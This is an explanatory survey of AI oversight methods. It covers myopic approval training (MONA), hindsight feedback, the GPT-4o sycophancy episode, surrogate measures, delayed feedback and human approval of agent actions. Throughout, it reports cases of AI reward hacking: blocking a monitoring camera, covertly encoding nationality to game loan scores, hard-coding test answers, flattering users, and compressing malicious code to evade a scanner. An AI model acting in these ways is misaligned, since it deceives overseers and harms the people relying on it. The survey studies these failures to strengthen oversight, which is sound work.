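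The AI learned to push in a single box when it got credit for only one step and the approval was accurate. As the horizon for credit grew longer, it blocked the camera more often. Noisy approval made the AI more likely to fail at the task, and it then needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizon. But very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all, so a poor forecast can be worse for safety than none.

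Another version of the grid required up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could be before the AI learned the hack. This helps little in practice, because a developer who doesn't know what the hack is cannot know how many steps it takes. A shorter horizon also doesn't always make performance worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91, because the attractive second step leads to a bad ending.

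The researchers also used MONA to train an AI that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as an untrained AI took to learn the intended behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack, rather than only keeping the AI from discovering how. The experiments are much weaker evidence about long, complicated work. The loan task had only two steps, a summary and a decision, and it was easy to write a useful rule for scoring the summary.

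### Six ways to produce an approval score

MONA leaves open how the overseer arrives at the approval score. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods and rank them roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the score comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The AI can learn only actions that fit the overseer's own plan |
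| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues | The overseer may misjudge what the AI is doing |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market, makes the estimate | The predictor may spot a reward hack and score it highly without telling the overseer |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The AI can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
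| 5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| 6. The AI finishes the task for real, and the overseer uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge plans they could not have produced themselves. The first three methods use predictions and the last three use results.

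Using results makes training less safe than using predictions, even though results are usually better evidence, because the AI can then be rewarded for steps whose benefits nobody expected. If dropping the smoking question leads to good figures in April, a score that uses those figures will favour dropping it, even if nobody on the board knows why the figures improved.

Prediction markets can cause the same problem even if nobody waits until April. In the loan environment, traders might notice that the AI had hidden nationality in its summary and correctly bet that it would earn a high reward. The overseer would then reward the summary without learning about the trick. To avoid this, the market would have to predict what the overseer actually wants rather than the measured reward.

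One test in the loan experiment based approval on results. For each summary the AI wrote, the researchers had a frozen copy of the AI, which was no longer learning, make the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval score. Because the frozen copy never changed, the AI could no longer coordinate with its future self. It learned to influence the copy instead. It gave summaries a positive or negative tone according to nationality, and the copy responded to the tone. The multi-step hack came back even though the AI received credit for only one step.

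Current training methods often rely on results in this way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives less guidance about each step as tasks get longer. Researchers therefore want a score for every step, and nearly all the methods in the survey try to get one without asking people to label each one. *TRCA* (2026) describes two common solutions. One is to continue from a step many times and see how often the attempts succeed, and the other is to look back over a finished attempt and estimate what each step contributed. Both may help an AI learn faster, but scoring every step does not make training safe in MONA's sense if the scores come from outcomes.

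### A first attempt to learn the approval score

In the grid experiment, the approval score came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer could make. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to study less perfect overseers. Heath first confirmed the original difference between ordinary training and MONA using result files that Farquhar's team had released, without repeating the full training. Under ordinary training, the AI hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

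Heath then replaced the exact score with one learned from examples. One small statistical model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the chance that it would lead to hacking. The approval score was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run with a learned score, the AI never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and usually failed at the task.

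This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an AI that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to work out how to block the camera first. Heath trained this version for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each set-up once. Heath notes that with more training, the AI might have learned the task, the hack or neither, and suggests that the learned scores may have been too weak to teach any consistent behaviour. The result does show that avoiding reward hacking is an incomplete measure of success, since an AI that achieves almost nothing can also avoid it.

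### What MONA cannot teach and what it cannot stop

In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but experts later recognised it as brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such moves because it credits each move with the eventual win. Farquhar and colleagues think that finding them would be difficult or impossible with MONA, since a human overseer would have given Move 37 a low score. The move is like action B if the estimate for B were far too low.

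How much this matters depends on how far people can trust the final score. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when a strange proposal for a health budget improves the figures, it may have improved people's health or only the figures. MONA gives up both the strange strategies that work and those that only improve the score. The AI can recover some of the good ones by explaining its reasoning before the overseer scores the step, but this also gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one.

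MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the coding environment, the AI could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can likewise earn a high rating by flattering the user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, but this is a practical judgement that depends on the size of the step. If the AI put the survey change and the clinic closures into the same March package, the whole scheme would be a single step and MONA would not protect against it. Steps therefore have to be small enough to judge, and a package that changes forty budget lines is probably too large.

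Given these costs, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They preferred better monitoring, because they assumed people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. But they warned against using a weak monitor as part of the training score. Suppose an AI learning to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and ordinary training penalises it whenever a scanner catches the malicious code. The AI may then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not reward the compression, because nobody would expect compressed code to be more useful. Farquhar and colleagues therefore saw a case for using MONA earlier where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

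### Who should make the prediction?

Five years before the MONA paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on approval made an AI much less capable without making it clearly safer. Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, defended the approach in reply. They mainly disagreed about whether approval can be anything other than a prediction of consequences.

Ngo's first concern was how much training on approval demands of the overseer. When an AI sends an email, a developer using ordinary reinforcement learning can give it no reward at first and judge the email once a reply arrives, but an overseer giving approval has to decide immediately. Ngo argued that to train a highly capable AI this way, the overseer would have to foresee every useful method the AI might learn, and would probably need to be more intelligent than the AI.

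Ngo also questioned whether approval changes what the AI learns. For any approval score M, there is a reward that leads ordinary training to the same best behaviour:

reward = M(this action) − γ × M(best next action)

If an AI has to plan ahead to earn a reward, it may also have to plan ahead to predict approval of a single step. Training on approval of single steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI won't plan ahead, and Shah agreed. Ngo acknowledged that training on approval and training on reward are not equivalent if the AI can interfere with its own training.

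Shah replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. If developers cannot trust the AI to choose what people would consider good, a person should make the prediction, perhaps with help from AI. Shah mainly argued that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in reward. For example, an AI that earns a point for every berry it collects could benefit from seizing all the land where berries grow, but an overseer who scores individual actions would see the attempt and disapprove.

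Ngo was not persuaded, because an overseer who gave rewards could also penalise the takeover after noticing it. If the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries, the AI will learn to acquire power whenever the overseer expects power to help. Ngo thought approval good enough to train a capable AI would have to track consequences closely, so developers might as well look at the consequences directly.

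Shah answered that people often judge actions without forecasting their results. Most people reject killing one patient to give organs to five others, and they don't reach that judgment by estimating the effects. This matters for choices that depend on values. For example, a board member may vote against closing a clinic, whatever the effect on lung disease, because the service promised its patients a full course of treatment. But a rule like keeping promises rarely determines how much to spend. If the service could keep its promise under either of two budgets, the board still needs some idea of how each would affect people's health.

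The later experiments support Shah on one point and Ngo on another. In the loan experiment, the same imperfect rewards led to hidden discrimination under ordinary training but not under MONA, which supports Shah. This is consistent with Ngo's equivalence, which compares approval with a specially constructed reward that developers would be unlikely to use. But Shah had also suggested that an overseer could watch a whole series of actions before approving each one. Ngo objected that this would bring back the incentive for multi-step manipulation, and much the same problem appeared in the experiment with the frozen copy.

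Neither of them thought long-range prediction could disappear. Ngo accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades would have to include predictions under any method, because the results would arrive too late for training. Their dispute therefore matters more for the email, whose reply may arrive tomorrow, than for the clinics. For the clinics, approval training leaves the ten-year forecast to the board, and if the board gets it badly wrong, the AI learns to make proposals that reflect the mistake.

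Shah expected the overseer to manage this by being more capable than the AI in training, with the help of other AI systems. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who doubts that those methods will work, still sees promise in the basic idea of approval. His *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) discusses two unsolved problems that the AI researcher Abram Demski raised. The first is that an advanced AI might consider billions of plans, far too many for people to rate. Developers would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute's judgements could drift away from the real person's. The second is that the overseer's knowledge limits what the AI can do. If the AI suggested a treatment based on biology that no board member understood, the board could refuse and perhaps lose a great benefit. It could also approve the treatment on trust, but then its approval would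 no longer include its own forecast.

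## Feedback that arrives after the outcome

A board that cannot judge an unfamiliar treatment in advance might prefer to wait and see how the patients do. This hindsight feedback seems to remove the need for a forecast, and it corrects a weakness of ratings given in advance. But it also gives an AI other ways to earn a good score, and it arrives too late to guide the next decision when effects are slow to appear, as with lung disease.

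### How an AI's answer can shape its own rating

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more common. The raters usually judge an answer right after reading it. If someone asks which television to buy, much of what the rater knows about the televisions comes from the answer, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making the purchase sound better than it is.

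Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A world model, which need not read the conversation, simulates what follows, such as whether the television has the features the user needed.
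3. The evaluator looks at the conversation and the outcome, then gives a rating.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case, the chatbot could see a table of three options with their prices and eight features, and the user had to ask about them. The chatbots were small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

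The researchers also calculated how well each user actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed to meet the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television was $1,000, a user who paid $1,500 for another suitable one scored about 0.67.

On the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' true score was −0.71, much worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, the average rating fell to 0.41 and the true score rose to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one, the true score was still 0.12, so a fairly crude simulator was enough to prevent most of the harm.

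Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who shopped for items with hidden features. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the item met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
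| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an overseer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice. It is weaker evidence about value-laden choices, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a question of fact. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not tell whether they had missed a good purchase. A health board has the same problem when it rejects a proposal, since it never sees what would have happened.

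The method also needs outcomes to arrive within the period the evaluator sees. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps ahead, the error in comparing two courses of action is at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards in one step, where γ again gives later rewards less weight. If the health board discounts the future by 1% a month, so that γ = 0.99, this bound is still 96% of the largest possible error after three months of results, and 30% after ten years. The guarantee is useful for a television, whose faults appear soon after purchase, but almost useless for a clinic closure judged after three months.

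### The choice between foresight and hindsight feedback

In reply to this proposal, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, which needs only one step, but warn that it can reward schemes that take several steps. Their test with a frozen copy of the AI showed that such schemes can return even when training credits only one step at a time. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to use foresight feedback and find other ways to deal with flattery.

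Each kind of feedback is therefore open to a different kind of manipulation. If the board rates proposals in advance (foresight feedback), the AI can gain by describing the clinic closures persuasively. The AI can also gain under hindsight feedback, where the board rates proposals after seeing the figures, but this takes a longer plan in which it first drops the survey question about smoking.

The shopping experiments gave the chatbot little opportunity to carry out a long plan, because it could not alter the televisions or the test of whether they met the user's requirement. The budget AI can alter what the health service measures, and simulation solves this only if the simulator predicts the right outcome. Dropping the question will look beneficial if the simulator predicts next year's reported smoking rate, but not if it predicts lung disease. Keeping the AI's sales pitch out of the simulator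 makes no difference here, because the simulator still needs what the board approved as input.

Hindsight is better when results arrive quickly and the AI cannot influence how anyone records them. The number of weekend operations meets both conditions if the hospitals do the counting. Foresight is safer when an early step could corrupt a later measurement. The board might try to combine the two by using results only to improve its own judgement, then scoring the AI's next proposals in advance. But if the board sees good figures after it drops a survey question and concludes that shorter surveys improve health, it will start to approve shorter surveys, and the AI will again benefit from the trick.

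### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with immediate ratings on a large scale when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how it used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

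A thumbs-up usually records how an answer seems at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an encouraging answer but regret quitting six months later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

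Before the update's release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In this case, the testers' vague foresight was more accurate than the feedback from automated tests and users.

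OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. After completing the release, the company took about two days to act and about four to undo it.

That was a quick correction for a service with 500 million weekly users. It was possible because the flattery was obvious in individual conversations and OpenAI still had the old model. If the update had made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over a year, two days of monitoring would probably have missed it. Restoring the old model also could not undo what users had already done on the new one's advice.

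### Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

When the outcome is years away, an overseer can look for a surrogate measure, which is something observable early that can be used in place of the outcome. Doctors use tumour size as a surrogate when they cannot wait to see how long patients live. For the health board, the obvious surrogate for lung disease is the number of people who quit smoking.

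Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction. The method uses two sets of data. One is an experiment that shows how a policy affects the early measures. The other is older data in which researchers can see both the early measures and the late outcome. In the simplest case, with one early measure, the calculation is:

predicted late effect = effect on the early measure × change in the late outcome per unit of the early measure

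Suppose a trial shows that 1,000 fewer people would quit if the clinics closed. In older records, each drop of 100 in the number of people who quit is associated with three more cases of serious lung disease ten years later. The predicted effect is then 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 extra cases. With several early measures, the board would repeat this calculation for each and add the results.

This works only if the policy affects the late outcome entirely through the early measures, a condition known as surrogacy. If nurses at the clinics also spot early signs of lung disease and refer people for treatment, closing the clinics will do harm that the number of quitters does not reflect. The older data must also be comparable, meaning that the same early results lead to the same later ones in both settings. Finally, the experiment must have no hidden differences between the people affected by the policy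 and those who were not.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The team hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from its early results, using data from three other places to link early and late employment. The table compares this prediction with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

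| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The simple method went badly wrong because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. With six quarters of data, the surrogate index came close to the nine-year result. This is encouraging for the board, whose own delay is about as long. However, the researchers knew that six quarters were enough, and that three were not, only because they had the nine-year results to compare. They also show that one cannot tell from the two sets of data alone whether the assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of early measures that have matched late outcomes in several past studies, though it would not help with a new kind of policy.

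Surrogates are most likely to fail when someone is trying to improve them. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, clicks on informative advertisements are a good sign that people will buy the product. An advertiser who judges new advertisements by clicks alone will favour clickbait, which attracts clicks without creating any interest in buying. Likewise, a budget AI that learns from the number of quitters might replace the clinics with an app that persuades many people to stop for a week. The early figures would improve, but most of those people might soon smoke again. Using more measures, such as a blood or breath test after six months, makes this harder but lengthens the wait.

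Hidden common causes can also mislead. People who quit without help may exercise more and have better jobs, so their good health is only partly due to quitting. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term benefits. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure but makes the late outcome worse.

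### How often early results point the wrong way

Internet companies have more experience with this problem than most governments, because the largest run at least 10,000 experiments a year and cannot wait months for each result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought it rare for a change to look good in the short run and turn out to be harmful, or the reverse. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also studied 200 Netflix tests, concludes that running more short tests is probably worth the loss of reliability.

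The exceptions matter for oversight because several involve quality. Facebook removed some of the rules that kept low-quality posts out of one group's feeds. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, it was less active than other users. When YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. An overseer who relied on the early figures would have made the wrong decision in both cases.

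The reassuring overall figure is also weaker evidence for the health board than it looks. Two months is short compared with ten years, and companies usually stop experiments early if the results are very good or very bad, which leaves few long-run results for extreme changes. Sigerson and colleagues also report a case of deliberate gaming. If users who return after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises the early figure and breaks its link with the later one. The workshop concluded that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

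Google has run such experiments on search advertising. Showing more advertisements brings in more money at first, but people who see poor ones gradually learn to ignore them all. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated this slow learning from the immediate effect. They showed two groups different advertisements for months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference in clicking after that had to come from what people had learned earlier.

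This method produced no results until the months were over, so the team added a group whose members changed every day. People in that group saw the new advertisements for only one day, and by comparing them with users who had seen the advertisements for longer, the team could measure the learning as it happened. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. If half of such a change happens in the first month, a two-week test captures 29% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

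Google then built a model that predicted the slow effect from early measures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influence on this effect was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads linked to. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

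In this case, feedback reduced the need for foresight, but only after Google had learned from several long studies what to predict. Each study took about three months, and the team still complained that it had very little data. It also found the effects of changes to the page design much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the advertisements. A health board that waits ten years for each result will complete only a few studies during its members' careers.

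### Correcting with old information

Suppose the board has a good measure, but the figures always describe the situation some months ago. Let x(t) be the distance from the target in month t, and let d be the delay in months. Each month, the board removes a fraction k of the error shown in the latest figures:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t − d)

The error eventually disappears only if k is between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The upper limit comes from trying a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ, which gives λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + k = 0. The error dies out if every solution λ has an absolute value below 1. As k increases from zero, the first solutions to reach absolute value 1 do so at an angle of π/(2d + 1), when k equals the upper limit. The error then keeps swinging from one side of the target to the other, with a full cycle every 4d + 2 months. Above the limit, the swings grow.

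A stricter limit, dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹, lets the board approach the target without overshooting. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) uses the same expression to guarantee stability more generally, including when corrections and delays vary over time.

| Delay (months) | Limit for stability | Limit for no overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
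| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 120 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Suppose the service has been doing 100 too few operations a month for some time, and the board adds half of the reported shortfall each month, so k = 0.5. If the figures are one month old, the board overshoots by 25 operations and then settles near the target. If they are five months old, with the same k, the service reaches the target after two months, but the reports still show a shortfall of 100. The board keeps adding operations and ends up 225 above the target. It then cuts too far, and each swing is larger than the last.

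The same equation applies if the figures are current but the board's actions take d months to work. Lung disease responds to smoking policy after about 120 months, so a board that reacted only to lung disease figures could safely correct no more than 1.3% of the error each month. To avoid overshooting, it would have to correct less than about 0.3% each month, and removing half of the error would then take around 14 years.

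The board could act faster if it kept track of corrections that had not yet shown up in the figures. After adding 100 operations, it would stop and wait for them to show up. But it would have to predict how much its corrections will achieve, which is easy for operations and much harder for clinics. Prediction can therefore partly replace caution, and the less the board can predict, the more gently it has to correct.

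### How much the board does before it can see the harm

The number of steps taken before a harm becomes visible is the step rate multiplied by the delay. At one package a month, 120 packages go through before lung disease appears ten years later. If the board can instead detect the problem after three months by counting quitters, only three go through. But if the AI makes 300 small changes a month, it makes 36,000 before lung disease appears, or 900 before the board detects the problem by counting quitters. Dividing each package into smaller steps doesn't help if the AI takes proportionately more of them, because the total change before the first warning is the same.

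Small effects also take longer to detect. Suppose the region normally has 2,000 new cases of serious lung disease a year, with a random variation of about √2,000, or 45. If the closures eventually caused 30 extra cases a year, the board could not detect them in a single year's figures. Over n years, there would be 30n extra cases and a random variation of about 45√n. The extra cases would take about nine years to reach twice the random variation, on top of the ten years before the first of them appeared.

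A closure half as large would cause 15 extra cases a year and take about 36 years to detect by the same test. Halving the effect makes detection take four times as long because random variation grows with the square root of time. This is a serious problem for Lindblom's small steps, which limit the harm from each mistake but can also make the mistake take much longer to detect.

The board can reduce this risk by setting different speeds for different parts of the budget. It could let the AI adjust operating sessions every month but allow only one change to the clinics each year, and make that change large enough in one district to have a measurable effect. It must first know which items have slow effects. Predicting this is much easier than predicting the number of future cases, but a board that had never considered lung disease would put the clinics on the fast schedule.

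### What delay costs a learner

Computer scientists use a general measure called regret to work out how much delayed feedback reduces a learner's reward. Regret is the difference between the total reward from making the best single choice every time and the learner's actual total. A good learner's average regret per decision falls towards zero as it gains experience.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on how outcomes are generated. If outcomes follow a fixed pattern with random variation, delay adds to regret by an amount that depends on the largest number of decisions waiting for feedback at once. For the board, that number is again the step rate times the delay. The board would make about 120 decisions before any results arrived, but could then learn almost normally.

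If outcomes can change in any way at all, delay multiplies regret. The standard method for this case runs several copies of an ordinary learner and lets each copy act again only after it has received feedback on its last decision. With a delay of d steps, it needs d + 1 copies, and each makes a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the n decisions. If one learner without delay has regret of at most c√n, where c is a constant, the copies together have regret of at most:

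(d + 1) × c√(n/(d + 1)) = c√((d + 1)n)

With monthly decisions and a ten-year delay, the board would need 121 copies, each acting about once a decade. The limit on regret would be √121 = 11 times as high as without delay. The board would need 121 years to guarantee the average performance that a learner without delay could guarantee after one year. These are worst-case guarantees, so the board might well do better.

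Later work has improved the methods, but delay still weakens their guarantees. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, study learners who see only the result of the option they chose. In their best guarantee, delay adds a term that grows with the square root of the total delay across all decisions, or √(dn) if each of n decisions has delay d. *Decentralized Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Feedback Delays* (2026) proves that, for networks of learners, no method can avoid a term that grows at this rate in the worst case.

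Like Millner and Heyen's model, these results apply better to drug prices than to clinics. The standard measure of regret assumes that the best alternative would have faced the same circumstances, but closing a clinic in March changes who smokes, who is ill and which nurses are available in every later month. A board with low regret by this measure might still have done far better if it had kept the clinics open from the start.

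## Human checks on what deployed agents do

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites, and they can ask for permission hundreds of times in one session. A health board that votes on twelve packages a year has time to read them, but a person overseeing an agent may not. Oversight depends heavily on whether people really judge each request. Most of the evidence on this comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Overseeing an agent should be easier for them than for a health board, because they can often see within minutes whether a program works.

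### Four points at which to check

| Check | What the person sees | Time for a decision | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One proposed command or a short description | Seconds | Effects that the description leaves out, and harm that builds up over many acceptable actions |
| Live monitoring | The agent's output as it works, with a way to stop it | Seconds to minutes | Anything that happens before the person notices |
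| Batch review | A finished set of changes | Minutes to hours | Actions that left no trace in the finished work |
| Audit | Logs, records and complaints | Days to months | Anything that nobody recorded |

People usually combine several kinds of checks. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners set some limits in advance, watched some work as it happened and reviewed some afterwards. How closely they checked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had.

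Nobody can approve every action in a long task, so guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Overseers can relax the checks as an agent proves reliable. A health board might let its AI reorder bandages freely but require a vote before the AI can close a clinic.

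Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

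The duty is also limited to high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification in which an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent usually is not. The board's budget AI might also fall outside the category, since it moves money between services and does not decide individual cases. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Developers have some time to solve this, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review.

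### Approving actions one at a time

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most commercial products show the person approving an action a raw command on a single line. This may not be enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information.

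People also approve actions they understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action in plain language.

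The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since few people would mind an assistant phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The accounts weren't their own, and they might have been more careful if they had been.

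A larger experiment tested whether people notice dangerous actions. The AI company Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

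The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with automated ones. Even so, such a low catch rate is strong evidence that long runs of permission prompts are a poor safeguard. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most of the requests are probably safe.

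Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect taste, but people seem to think harder about a plan than about a command. This complicates the advice to keep steps small. A package that changes forty budget lines is too large to judge, but people might pay even less attention to forty separate votes.

Many developers often approve some agent actions without close review, even if they review code carefully or know about the risks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review,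 compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

### Watching an agent and stopping it

As people gain experience, many stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this change among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

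Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They were mostly steering the work, which does not tell us whether they would have noticed a harmful action in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch closely for that long. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

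Another AI can monitor an agent without getting bored. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) had five AI supervisors watch recorded runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would end in failure and 25 in success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it with a different action. Each run had about 17 of these checkpoints, and the supervisor could intervene at only one.

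The researchers then restored the shop to its state at that moment and let the original agent continue ten times, five with the replacement action and five with its own. The supervisor's score was the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate without it, so runs that would have recovered anyway did not raise the score. In a separate test, the researchers showed most of the same models the whole failed run, told them it had failed and had them choose one action to change.

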